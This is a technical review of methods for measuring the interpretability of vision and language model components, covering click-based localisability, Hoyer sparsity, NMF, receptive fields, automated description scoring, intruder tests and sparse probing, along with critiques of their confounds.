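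*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measures localisability without a fixed list of concepts. A participant first studies an explanation of a component: a synthetic image that strongly activates it, nine photographs on which it scores high, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where it fires. The participant then sees a new photograph and clicks where the component should fire. Clicking prevents participants from reaching the right answer by eliminating wrong ones, as they partly can in forced-choice tests.

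Each click needs a right answer to compare it with. Colin and colleagues use a heatmap from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records the effect on the component's score. They convert the heatmap value at the click into a percentile *p*, the share of pixels with a value no higher than that one. They also find the percentile *p_μ* of the heatmap's mean value. The score is then

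*s* = 0.5 × *p* / *p_μ*, if *p* < *p_μ*

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *p_μ*) / (1 − *p_μ*), otherwise

If the mean lies at the 80th percentile, a click at the 95th scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.20 = 0.875, and a click at the 40th scores 0.5 × 0.40/0.80 = 0.25. A click on the hottest pixel always scores 1.

The score of 0.5 that Colin and colleagues call the chance level is the score for a pixel of average activation, not the average score of random clicks. Random clicks have percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their average score is 0.75 − 0.5*p_μ*, or 0.35 in the example. They score lower on concentrated heatmaps, where the mean usually lies at a high percentile, than on diffuse ones. People tend to click on the main object rather than at random, and a component that matters for classifying the image will often fire there. Colin and colleagues report no scores for people who clicked without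 seeing the explanation, which would have shown how high people score from this habit alone.

The study covered six vision transformers. Two of them, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were ordinary image classifiers trained on labelled images. The other four were foundation models about the size of ViT-B, trained for reuse in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. Colin and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on each model's final representation, with 38 active components per image patch.

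To choose comparable components, the researchers took one image from each of 559 broad ImageNet classes and selected the three components that contributed most to each model's classification of it, excluding any that fired on more than 10 percent of patches. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering between 545 and 1,305 different components. A pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons had suggested that testing many components a few times gives a steadier average than testing a few components many times. Of about 440 recruits, 377 passed the quality checks and gave about 13,400 responses across this test and a second one.

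The second test measures semanticity, or whether people can say *what* a component represents. Participants saw the same kind of explanation and wrote a short description. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the average CLIP similarity between the description and crops around the hottest point in each of the nine photographs. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, with 0.19 for mismatched pairs. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same component, measured with a model that compares sentences.

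The table gives the medians. Localisability is on a scale of 0 to 100, and the HSIC column lists scores for the same clicks, measured against heatmaps from a second method.

| Model | Localisability (RISE) | Localisability (HSIC) | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
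| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than a supervised model of the same size. On their main localisability score, ViT-B leads DINOv3 by 6.4 points and DINOv2 by 15. The check with HSIC, which like RISE alters the image and measures the effect, only partly supports this conclusion. ViT-B stays first, and DINOv2 and SigLIP stay at the bottom, but ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks to 1.4 points and ViT-S drops from second to fourth. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.71, which is not significant with six models (p = 0.11). The low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP seem reliable, but the gap between ViT-B and the other two foundation models depends heavily on the choice of heatmap.

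The semanticity results strengthen the case for ViT-B because they don't depend on a click. ViT-B still had the highest plausibility among the models of its size, and SigLIP the lowest, with six other judges in place of the CLIP model, which might have favoured CLIP's own components. Restricting the test to components that reappeared in a second SAE with a different random seed changed no model's localisability by more than 3.3 points.

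Models with high localisability also tended to have high semanticity. Localisability had a correlation of 0.84 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. These correlations are between averages for six models, so they don't establish that an individual component that is easy to point to is also easy to name. With so few models, the finding that interpretability is unrelated to performance doesn't rule out a moderate trade-off. Even the correlation of −0.77 between plausibility and accuracy at outlining objects was not statistically significant.

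### Concentration and spread

What did track localisability was how concentrated the heatmaps were. Colin and colleagues call this locality and measure it with a formula from Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004):

*H* = (√*n* − *L1*/*L2*) / (√*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of entries in a list, such as the pixels of a heatmap or the weights of a component. *L1* is the sum of their absolute values, and *L2* is the square root of the sum of their squares. *H* is 1 when only one entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries have the same non-zero absolute value. Multiplying every entry by the same non-zero constant does not change *H*. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses the measure for that reason, but acknowledges that it arguably captures skewness more than sparsity.

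If four of 100 weights equal *a* and the rest are zero, then *L1* is 4*a*, *L2* is 2*a*, and *H* = (10 − 2)/9 = 0.89. If 25 are equal and the rest are zero, *H* is 0.56. One hundred weights drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero give about 0.22, so a dense component with no structure still scores above zero. *H* also depends on the number of weights. Four equal weights among 10,000 score 0.99, so it is unsafe to compare components from inputs of different sizes.

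The score does not depend on where the weights are. If the 100 weights form a 10 × 10 image, the four non-zero ones score 0.89 whether they form a block or sit in the four corners, so spatial spread needs its own measure. A simple one is the root-mean-square distance of the weights from their centre, which is 0.7 pixels for the block and 6.4 for the corners. This measure would still rate a component for a pair of eyes as badly localised, although the component covers two compact areas. Counting connected patches would describe it better.

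Colin and colleagues averaged *H* over the heatmaps of each component's nine top photographs and then over all the components of a model. Across the six models, this average had a rank correlation of 0.91 with localisability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. They also tried to check whether the active pixels lie together, by measuring how much each heatmap shrinks under JPEG compression, since grouped areas compress better. More compressible heatmaps went with higher interpretability, but the correlation was significant only for agreement (−0.88); for localisability it was −0.64. Colin and colleagues point out that a uniform heatmap compresses as well as one with a single active pixel.

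There is therefore stronger evidence that most of the activation falls on few pixels than that the activation falls in one place. The link between locality and localisability is also partly circular, because RISE heatmaps determine the locality value, appear in the explanation and are used to score the clicks. This affects the link with people's written descriptions less, though participants saw the heatmaps before writing.

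Hoyer designed the formula for the factors of a matrix decomposition, so the same calculation works on a component's weights. It is informative when individual coordinates have a meaning, as pixels do, but the coordinates of a language model's residual stream usually don't. A direction that uses one coordinate has an *H* of 1, and a random rotation of the coordinate system would lower *H* to about 0.2 without changing what the component responds to. Having few non-zero weights in the residual stream is therefore not evidence that a component is interpretable. The measure makes more sense for weights over neurons or layers, where it could detect a mechanism scattered through the network, as in Braun and colleagues' blue-sky example.

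### The parts-based claim for NMF

The best-known claim about localised weights concerns non-negative matrix factorisation. Lee and Seung (1999), in *Learning the parts of objects by non-negative matrix factorization*, applied it to images of faces and obtained components that resembled mouths, noses and eyes. The argument is that non-negative components can't cancel one another, so they must add up, as parts combine into a whole. Principal components, which can cancel, typically spread over the whole image.

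The result depended on the images. Hoyer reproduced it on the same faces, but on a second collection, in which the faces are less well aligned, NMF gave components that covered the whole face. On filtered patches of natural scenes, it gave round blobs instead of edges. *Online Learning for Matrix Factorization and Sparse Coding* (2009) similarly reports that NMF components were more localised than principal components on two sets of faces, but that neither method found localised components in natural patches. A dictionary-learning method that allowed about ten non-zero scores per patch did find localised components in the natural patches.

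*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (Donoho and Stodden, 2003) gives three conditions that together guarantee NMF finds the true parts. The images must be sums of parts. Each part, in each position it can take, must have some pixel that no other part uses (separated support). The images must also show the parts in every combination of positions (factorial sampling). Images of a synthetic figure with movable limbs can meet these conditions. Photographs of faces meet them only roughly at best, because features overlap, shadows cross them, and no collection contains every combination of eyes, noses and mouths, so non-negativity alone doesn't guarantee that NMF will find parts.

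Hoyer's experiments show why sparse scores and sparse weights need separate measurements. He added constraints to NMF that fix *H* at a chosen value, either for the weights of each component or for its scores across images. On the faces where plain NMF finds parts, setting *H* to 0.8 for the weights also gave parts, but setting it to 0.8 for the scores gave components that covered the whole face. This is because when only a few components describe each image, each one has to account for more of it. He gives the example of a doctor who assumes that each disease is rare but can cause many symptoms, so the scores across patients are sparse but the weights across symptoms are not.

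An SAE's penalty or TopK rule likewise acts on the scores, so a low L0 is no evidence that each component uses few coordinates.

Sparse weights can also be scattered. Jenatton, Obozinski and Bach (2009), in *Structured Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, observe that ordinary sparsity constraints limit only the number of non-zero entries, and their method also restricts the shapes those entries may form. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) compares 36 components from each of several methods on face images. NMF produced sparse patterns with no spatial constraint, while the structured method selected compact areas that corresponded better to natural segments of a face. The difference is visible in pictures of the components, and most of this literature relies on such pictures instead of measuring spatial spread. A method that imposes compact shapes will find them whether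 or not the data contain compact parts, so the shapes alone are not evidence that it found the right parts.

### How much text a component needs

In a language model, a component's score belongs to a single token, so it is easy to see where the component fires but harder to see how much of the preceding text the score depends on. Liu and Han measure this with the effective receptive field (ERF), which is roughly how many tokens are enough to make the component fire, counting back from the token on which it fires.

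For each ICA component, they find the example with the largest absolute score, then collect all examples with the same sign and at least half that absolute score, usually about 20. They run the model on each example's last token, then on its last two tokens, and so on up to eleven, stopping at the first length at which the component has its original sign and ranks among the 15 strongest. If this never happens, they record a length of eleven. The component's ERF is the average of these lengths.

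A component for the word "after" in GPT-2 Small has an ERF of 1.0, so the token alone is sufficient. Another, which responds to references to a spokesperson, has an ERF of 5.3. In Gemma 2 2B, a component that responds when the text refers back to one of two alternatives has an ERF of 8.6. In the three language models that Liu and Han studied, components that depend only on the token itself dominate the early layers and remain common in later ones. Components with the longest receptive fields are often most frequent in the middle layers.

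ERF also fell as kurtosis rose, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Selecting components for high kurtosis therefore tends to favour those tied to particular tokens or short phrases. Liu and Han suggest that this is why earlier work found higher automated interpretability scores for high-kurtosis components, since when a single word triggers a component, the cause is visible in the top examples. They present this as a correlation, not a demonstrated explanation.

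ERF is an average, so it doesn't show how much examples vary. A component that needs one token in half its examples and at least eleven in the other half has an ERF of 6, the same as one that always needs six. An example that needs a hundred tokens counts as 11. ERF also measures how far back the necessary text reaches, but doesn't identify which words in it matter. Cutting the text also moves the target token close to the start of the sequence, where language models often have unusual activations, and this may change the score for reasons unrelated to meaning.

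The ranking rule can raise a component's ERF even when context has no effect. In the embedding layer, the activation depends only on the token, so adding text cannot change a component's score. Liu and Han still report an ERF of 1.7 for one embedding component in Gemma 2 2B, probably because it ranked below 15th on about 7 percent of its examples and each of those counted as 11. The rule would also mean something different for an SAE. If only 32 components are active on a token, reaching the top 15 means being in the stronger half, whereas in a full ICA decomposition of GPT-2 Small it means ranking in the top 15 of 768. Comparing ERF between the two methods would require a rule that accounts for this difference.

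### Focal components that resist naming

A component can fire in a small, predictable place and still have no clear description. DINOv3 and ViT-S have almost the same localisability (79.6 and 80.3), but people's descriptions of DINOv3's components were less plausible and agreed less with one another. The difference in plausibility was about a sixth of the gap between ViT-S and mismatched pairs.

Each trial of the click test pairs a component with an image for which it mattered, so participants know that the component fires somewhere in the image and only have to say where. They can click correctly on a dog's face without knowing whether the component responds to dogs, eyes or fur. Including photographs on which the component does not fire would help to distinguish these possibilities.

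The same problem arises in text. Liu and Han labelled randomly chosen components by hand, and described one in Gemma 2 2B as "Apostrophe with unknown pattern". Its ERF was at the 11-token limit, so whether it fires probably depends on text well before the apostrophe. A person asked where it fires would choose an apostrophe and might well be right, but couldn't say why it fires on that apostrophe and not the next.

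## Testing whether a component can be predicted

Prediction tests, unlike the click test, also include inputs on which the component does not fire. A judge, either a person or a language model, has to tell these apart from inputs on which it does fire, using either a written description of the component or examples of it firing.

### From examples to a score

Bills and colleagues (2023) set the pattern in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which GPT-4 described neurons of GPT-2 and then predicted their scores from the descriptions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted the procedure to SAEs and released it as a program called Delphi. It has five steps:

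1. Run the network over a large body of text and record the component's score on every token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, in stretches of 256.
2. Pick texts on which the component fires. They used 40, each 32 tokens long.
3. Show these to a language model, the describer, with the firing tokens marked and their scores listed, and ask for a short description.
4. Give the description and a set of new texts to the judge, usually another language model, and ask for predictions.
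5. Compare the predictions with what the component did.

Step 1 determines which components can get a score. In an SAE with 131,000 components on Gemma 2 9B, 15 percent never fired in the 10 million tokens. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5 percent never fired, so many of the components that seemed dead do fire in longer stretches.

Step 4 needs texts that the describer has not seen. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that Delphi's current code uses the same random seed to draw the describer's texts and the test texts. As a result, the describer had already seen 10 of the 50 test texts for each component.

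### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

In simulation, the judge predicts the component's score on every token of every test text. The result is the Pearson correlation between the actual scores *a* and the predicted scores *p*, taken over all tokens at once:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²)

The correlation *r* between predicted and actual activations is 0 at chance. Doubling every prediction or adding a constant to all of them leaves *r* unchanged, so the judge only has to predict how activations vary, not their absolute size. Cunningham and colleagues used this score. The test texts are usually a mix of the component's top texts and random ones, which gives steadier results from a small sample but makes strong firing far more common than in ordinary text.

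A correlation computed over all tokens at once also gives a judge credit for identifying which texts activate the component. Suppose a test uses five top texts and five random ones, each 64 tokens long, and the component scores 1 on a quarter of the tokens in the top texts and 0 everywhere else. A judge who predicts 1 for every token in the top texts and 0 for the rest gets a correlation of 0.38, even though these predictions don't distinguish between tokens within a text.

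Chen measured this effect on 400 neurons from the data that Bills and colleagues published. GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 when all texts were pooled. Predicting each text's true average score on every token gives 0.288. The published files list each neuron's top five texts first, so predicting 1 on the first five texts and 0 on the others gives 0.227. GPT-4 was not given this order, so it could not have used it. GPT-4's correlation within texts, which is unaffected by differences in their averages, was 0.143. Unlike the pooled correlation, this shows that GPT-4 located the right tokens to some extent.

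An SAE component scores zero almost everywhere, so Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting whether it fires matters more than predicting how strongly. They therefore proposed two tests that are cheaper than simulation. In *detection*, the judge reads a whole text and predicts whether the component fires anywhere in it. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the text are marked, and the judge assesses whether they fit the description. For the description "the tight end position in American football", a text with the words "tight end" marked should pass, and one with "about" and "men" marked should fail. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 components with Llama 3.1 70B costs about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing, and between $3,600 and $18,700 for simulation.

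Researchers report the results as accuracy, F1, AUROC or balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of firing texts that the judge accepts and the share of non-firing texts that it rejects. It equals (1 + informedness) / 2, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

The tests overlap but measure different things. Across 800 descriptions of SAE components, fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation and 0.73 with detection, but simulation and detection had a correlation of only 0.44. One description, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It was enough to recognise a marked "is needed" as correct, but so many texts contain such verbs that it was useless for predicting which texts the component fires on. Another description, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and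 0.19 on simulation, because knowing that the component fires on a web address is not enough to predict which part of the address it fires on.

Paulo and colleagues also had people rate on a four-point scale how well 81 descriptions fitted texts on which the components fired. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. This supports using the automated scores to measure how good a description looks to people, but it doesn't show that people could use the description to make predictions.

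### The SAEBench version

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark that applies eight measures to more than 200 SAEs, use a form of detection. They sample 1,000 live components per SAE and collect their scores on 2 million tokens of text. GPT-4o-mini writes a description from marked texts, some with the highest scores and some sampled in proportion to score. The test set for each component then contains 14 shuffled texts: two with the highest scores, two sampled in proportion to score, and ten drawn at random from the remainder. The score is

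(number of texts that the judge classifies correctly) / 14

If none of the ten random texts activates the component, a judge who always answers "no" scores 10/14, or 0.71. A score of 0.80 is therefore 30 percent of the way from a useless description to a perfect one, and small differences in score between SAEs matter more than they appear to. Balanced accuracy would give that judge 0.5. Dead components are not sampled, so having many of them does not lower an SAE's score.

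Detection also assumes that most texts do not fire the component. A principal component scores above zero on roughly half of all tokens, so if researchers split it into positive and negative ends, nearly every 32-token text fires both. This leaves almost no non-firing texts to test against unless researchers set a threshold above zero, and the result will depend on that threshold. In a related result, Paulo and colleagues found that neurons scored higher when only the most active few on each token counted as firing, though still lower than SAE components.

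### How the choice of texts moves the score

Using random texts as negatives can make the test too easy. Suppose a component fires on the word "bank" only when it means the side of a river, and the describer writes "the word 'bank'". One percent of texts contain the word, and the component fires on 0.1 percent. The judge accepts every firing text and wrongly accepts only 0.9 percent of random non-firing texts. Its balanced accuracy is 0.995, even though the component does not fire on nine out of ten texts that fit the description. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Most of the components they studied fire on less than 0.1 percent of the data, so random negatives rarely contain the right word in the wrong context. They suggest taking negatives from texts on which components with similar directions fire, and note earlier findings that many descriptions fail to distinguish a component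 from its close relatives.

Running the test in reverse also exposes a description that is too broad. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a language model reads the description and writes five texts that should fire the component and five that should not. The researchers run all ten through the network, take the component's highest score on each, and average the scores within each group. If a component fires on "bank" only in the river sense but is described as "the word 'bank'", most of the texts written to fire it would probably concern money and leave it at zero. The reverse test can miss a description that is too narrow, because texts written from a description that covers only half of what fires a component can still all fire it.

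The strength of the examples matters both when writing a description and when testing it. Paulo and colleagues found that a describer given only top-scoring texts wrote narrow descriptions, which were good at rejecting non-firing texts but missed many texts with weaker scores. Descriptions written from texts across the whole range of scores covered more, lost less accuracy on weak examples, and had higher average fuzzing and detection scores. Paulo and colleagues could see this only because their test set took ten texts from each tenth of the component's range of scores. A test using only top texts would have hidden the misses of a narrow description, as a gallery of top examples does.

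The way a program prepares the texts can even reveal the answer. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE components, stores fuzzing results for a GPT-2 Small SAE. The firing texts are 17 tokens long and usually have the strongest token in the middle. The marks on the non-firing texts almost never include the middle token. Chen tested a rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. On 500 random components, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models given the descriptions. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from a version of the code that he had to infer. If the marks on non-firing texts were in random positions, the rule would score 0.880. A second rule, which only counts the marks and does not depend on the inferred code, scored 0.969.

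A simple rule can outperform the judges even if they don't use it. In the few cases where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models rarely followed it, but whether they used the number of marks is unsettled. Chen also compared one commercial judge's simulation scores on the stored texts with its scores on natural texts that had no such position cue. For the same 49 components, the average fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the ranking stayed similar (rank correlation 0.73). The natural texts were also longer and included more random ones, so the cue may not account for the whole fall. When Chen shuffled the descriptions among components, the score on natural texts dropped to 0.013, so nearly all of this judge's score on those texts came from the descriptions. Without such a control, a score may rank components reasonably well, but it is weak evidence of how good a description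 is in absolute terms.

### When the description is at fault

A low score means that this judge, with this description, could not predict the component on these texts. The component may be incoherent, but the describer may also have missed the pattern. Two components from Paulo and colleagues show how much this matters, and in opposite directions:

| Component | Examples given to the describer | Description, in brief | Fuzzing | Detection |
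|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | top-scoring only | buffers that separate or protect things | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| A | full range | buffers and zones, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| B | top-scoring only | food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| B | full range | words near prepositions, articles and signs of possession | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Component B would look uninterpretable to anyone who used only the full-range method, even though a good description of it exists. For component A, the description that makes the component look less tidy scores better.

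Writing several descriptions of a component and keeping the best is sensible, but it takes more test texts than researchers usually have. Chen found that, with ten texts per component, different descriptions scored best on two halves of the same test set for between a quarter and a third of components. Researchers also have to score the chosen description again on fresh texts, or the selection will inflate its score.

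van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how far the describer affects the scores of about 250 components each in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They used the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between components. It is 1 if every component keeps its score when something in the procedure changes. They either switched the describer between Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini or kept the description and reworded it.

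| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describer | Pythia-160M | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Describer | Apertus-8B | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Wording only | Pythia-160M | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Wording only | Apertus-8B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

Detection scores were the most stable when the describer changed. Fuzzing scores changed even when only the wording did, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on fuzzing alone. Human ratings agreed with fuzzing more than with any other test. These results are compatible because the studies used different judges and scoring formulas, and because the ICC also falls when all components have similar scores. Drawing new example texts affected simulation and detection scores more than either change in the table did.

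Some components also can't be described well by the texts that fire them. Paulo and colleagues mention one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. Its detection score was only 0.6, because it fires wherever such a word is likely to come next, and those places have little else in common. Components that depend on text further back than the 32 tokens shown to the describer are similarly hard to describe.

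### The intruder test

The describer can introduce errors, so one solution is to test components without descriptions. Chang and colleagues (2009) did this for topic models, which sort the vocabulary of a text collection into topics, each a list of words that tend to occur together. To find out whether a topic made sense to people, they added a word that did not belong and asked people to find it, without having to name the topic. In the list "goal, referee, striker, tariff, penalty", most people would pick "tariff". If the other words were unrelated, they could only guess. Subramanian and colleagues (2018) later applied the idea to sparse word vectors.

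Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, replace the words with short texts. For each trial, they choose one tenth of the component's range of scores at random and draw four firing texts from it. The fifth text, the intruder, fires other components but not this one. All five are 32 tokens long. They mark the firing tokens in the four texts and about the same number of random tokens in the intruder. The judge tries to pick the intruder, and random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The component's score is the judge's average accuracy over all tenths of the range.

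Paulo and Belrose did the test themselves on 56 components from SAEs in four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They averaged 65 percent accuracy overall and 78 percent on texts from the highest range. A third of the components scored over 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent. Most components had only 10 to 20 trials, so individual scores are rough. On ten trials, a component that makes no sense has a 12 percent chance of scoring 40 percent or more.

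Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same components were mostly somewhat lower than the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between the two. On a smaller set of 40 components with three to five trials each, the two human judges had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, while Claude had 0.86 with one and 0.69 with the other. The size of the judge matters, since the smaller Llama 3.1 8B picked the intruder only 27 percent of the time and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ones. Fuzzing and detection had correlations of 0.69 and 0.50 with the human intruder scores. Part of Claude's advantage over these two methods must come from doing the same task as the people. The human judges designed the test and could see the same component more than once, so people new to the test might do worse.

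The marks may also let a judge find the intruder without reading the texts. Some components fire on several adjacent tokens, while the marks in the intruder are placed at random, so a judge could pick the text with scattered marks. Neither Chen nor Paulo and Belrose measured how much accuracy this would give, but it would be easy to check with a rule that uses only the positions of the marks.

Paulo and Belrose tried replacing the judge with a small model that turns each text into a vector, assuming texts that activate the same component would have similar vectors. This is much faster, but its scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.48. They suspect that the vectors mostly reflect the topic of the whole text and carry little information about which token is marked.

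### Choosing between two images

Vision researchers developed a test that uses example images instead of descriptions. Borowski and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel applied it to nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Participants see nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They then choose which of two new photographs activates the unit more, so random guesses are right 50 percent of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues tested 84 randomly chosen units from each network, with 30 people per unit. They collected over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all their quality checks.

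When the example images were photographs, people were right about 80 percent of the time for every network. Synthetic images made to activate the unit helped less. People were no more accurate for networks with more parameters or more training data, and they were slightly less accurate for the newest than for GoogLeNet, the oldest.

These scores come from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs are the ones that activate the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with less extreme pairs. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and almost to chance when the examples were synthetic. High accuracy for a unit in the easy version did not reliably mean high accuracy in the harder one. The 80 percent score therefore measures how well people understand a unit's most extreme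 responses, which are a small part of what it does.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that human trials covering the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. To avoid this expense, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a measure of perceptual similarity between pairs of images, and took the photograph more similar to the strong examples as the answer. Colin and colleagues report that the automated scores correlate with the human ones, and that differences between networks come mainly from a minority of very uninterpretable units. Image similarity is a reasonable stand-in for human judgment when a unit responds to something visible such as a texture, but it would probably underrate a unit that responds to a category whose members look different from one another.

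Both the automated judge and the human participants can choose correctly by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If the least activating images all show corn and one of the two photographs shows corn, the other must be the answer. To test how much this helps, Colin and colleagues replaced the nine strong examples with images ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000, which give almost no information about what activates the unit, and left the rest of the task unchanged. People scored 60.0 percent on ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6 percent on ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

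In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 percent. Measured from its own baseline, ResNet-50 gains 23 points and ViT-B/32 about 26, which reverses their order. This reversal could be due to chance, because sampling error in the two baselines alone adds an uncertainty of about 3 points to the difference between the gains, which is itself only about 3 points. The reversal also disappears when each gain is divided by the distance between the baseline and 100 percent, since the result is about 57 percent for both networks. The control is therefore strong evidence that the raw scores should not be used to rank these two networks, but much weaker evidence that ViT-B/32 is the more interpretable one.

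The test also fits some decompositions better than others. A principal component has two ends, so its least activating images have content of their own, and a person who understands either end can answer correctly. An SAE component is exactly zero on nearly all images, so its "least activating" images would be an arbitrary selection. PCA could therefore get a higher forced-choice score than an SAE because people can answer by recognizing either end.

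### Narrow, broad and double meanings

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) states that the aim of automated scoring is to measure whether components respond to coherent, singular concepts. For example, a component that fires only on "Tuesday" responds to a single concept, as does one that fires only on names of days, but one that fires on both names of days and cooking terms does not.

Detection and fuzzing can give all three components a perfect score. The component with two meanings can get a perfect score if its description names both, as in Cunningham and colleagues' component for the number 5 and personal names. If the describer notices only the days, and the two meanings are equally common, the judge misses half of the firing texts and balanced accuracy falls to about 0.75. A vague description of a component with one meaning could also score about 0.75. With random negatives, "names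 of days" works nearly as well for the Tuesday component as for the one that fires on the name of any day, because few random texts mention a day. Negatives that mention Wednesday, or texts written from the description, would distinguish these two components.

The intruder test only mildly penalises a double meaning. Suppose the judge recognises both meanings perfectly and each of the four firing texts is equally likely to have either. In 1 case out of 8, all four share a meaning and the intruder is obvious. In 3 cases out of 8, they split two and two, and the intruder is still the only text that doesn't share a meaning with another. In the remaining half of the cases, they split three and one, so the judge has to guess which of two odd texts is the intruder. The expected accuracy is 0.125 + 0.375 + 0.25, or 75 percent. With three equally common meanings, it would be 56 percent. Both figures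 are well above the 20 percent expected from guessing, and the human average of 65 percent lies between them. A middling score could therefore come from a component with two or three clear meanings or from one with a single vague meaning. A random intruder also doesn't help distinguish the Tuesday component from the broader one, since almost any text without a day in it stands out from both.

The intruder test may miss a component's two meanings if they occur at different strengths. A component that fires strongly on days and weakly on cooking terms would score 100 percent with a perfect judge, because the four texts it fires on always come from the same tenth of its range. Paulo and Belrose ran a variant that can detect this, in which the component fires on all five texts but one comes from a different tenth. If most components had one meaning and either fired or did not, accuracy would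 stay near 20 percent. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, it reached 51 percent when four texts came from the highest tenth and one from the lowest, but fell to about 13 percent when four came from the lowest and one from the highest. Strong and weak firings therefore often look different, but this variant doesn't show whether the weak ones have another meaning or are fainter cases of the same one.

Forced choice is the least informative test for double meanings. If the nine strong examples show four clocks and five dogs, a participant can correctly choose a photograph of either. If the second meaning appears only at moderate strength, the easy version never shows it. Accuracy drops with less extreme photographs, which could be due to hidden second meanings or to a single meaning that becomes harder to see. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the units' activations have a smooth distribution with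 a single peak, and expected the less extreme images to reflect similar behaviour. However, two meanings whose ranges of activation overlap would also produce a single peak.

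## Labelled concepts and the effects of interventions

In prediction tests, researchers start from a component and look for a description of it. They can also start from a concept that people have already labelled, such as a profession in biographies or a breast pattern in photographs of birds, and look for the components that track it. Because the labels mark every occurrence of the concept, researchers can count the occurrences on which a component is inactive. Labels also make interventions easier to judge, because researchers know in advance what should change and what should stay the same.

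### Probing with a few components

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a labelled concept from a network's activations. If a probe can use every component, high accuracy shows that the information is present somewhere, but says nothing about any one component. *k*-sparse probing restricts the probe to *k* components. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Average each component's scores over all the tokens of a text.
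2. Compare each component's mean on texts with the concept and texts without it, and keep the *k* components with the largest difference.
3. Train a logistic regression on those *k* averages, using 4,000 texts.
4. Measure its accuracy on 1,000 other texts.

The 35 yes-or-no questions come from five datasets, for example whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a product review is positive. With *k* = 1 the classifier is a threshold on one component's average score. With *k* = 5 it uses five components, so a decomposition that has split the concept into a few pieces can also score well.

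In Gemma 2 2B, every SAE did much better than the raw coordinates of the residual stream, which reached an accuracy of 0.65. The SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range, so the measure was less useful for comparing SAEs with each other. Their lead over PCA grew substantially as *k* rose from 1 to 5, so a ranking of methods may depend on how many components the probe can use.

Step 2 also affects comparisons with PCA, because a difference between means grows with the size of the scores. It therefore favours high-variance principal components over ones that separate the two groups more cleanly but on a smaller scale. Step 1 discards information about where in the text a component fires. A component that fires on the word "refund" could help to identify negative reviews without responding to sentiment in general, and high accuracy on one dataset would not rule this out.

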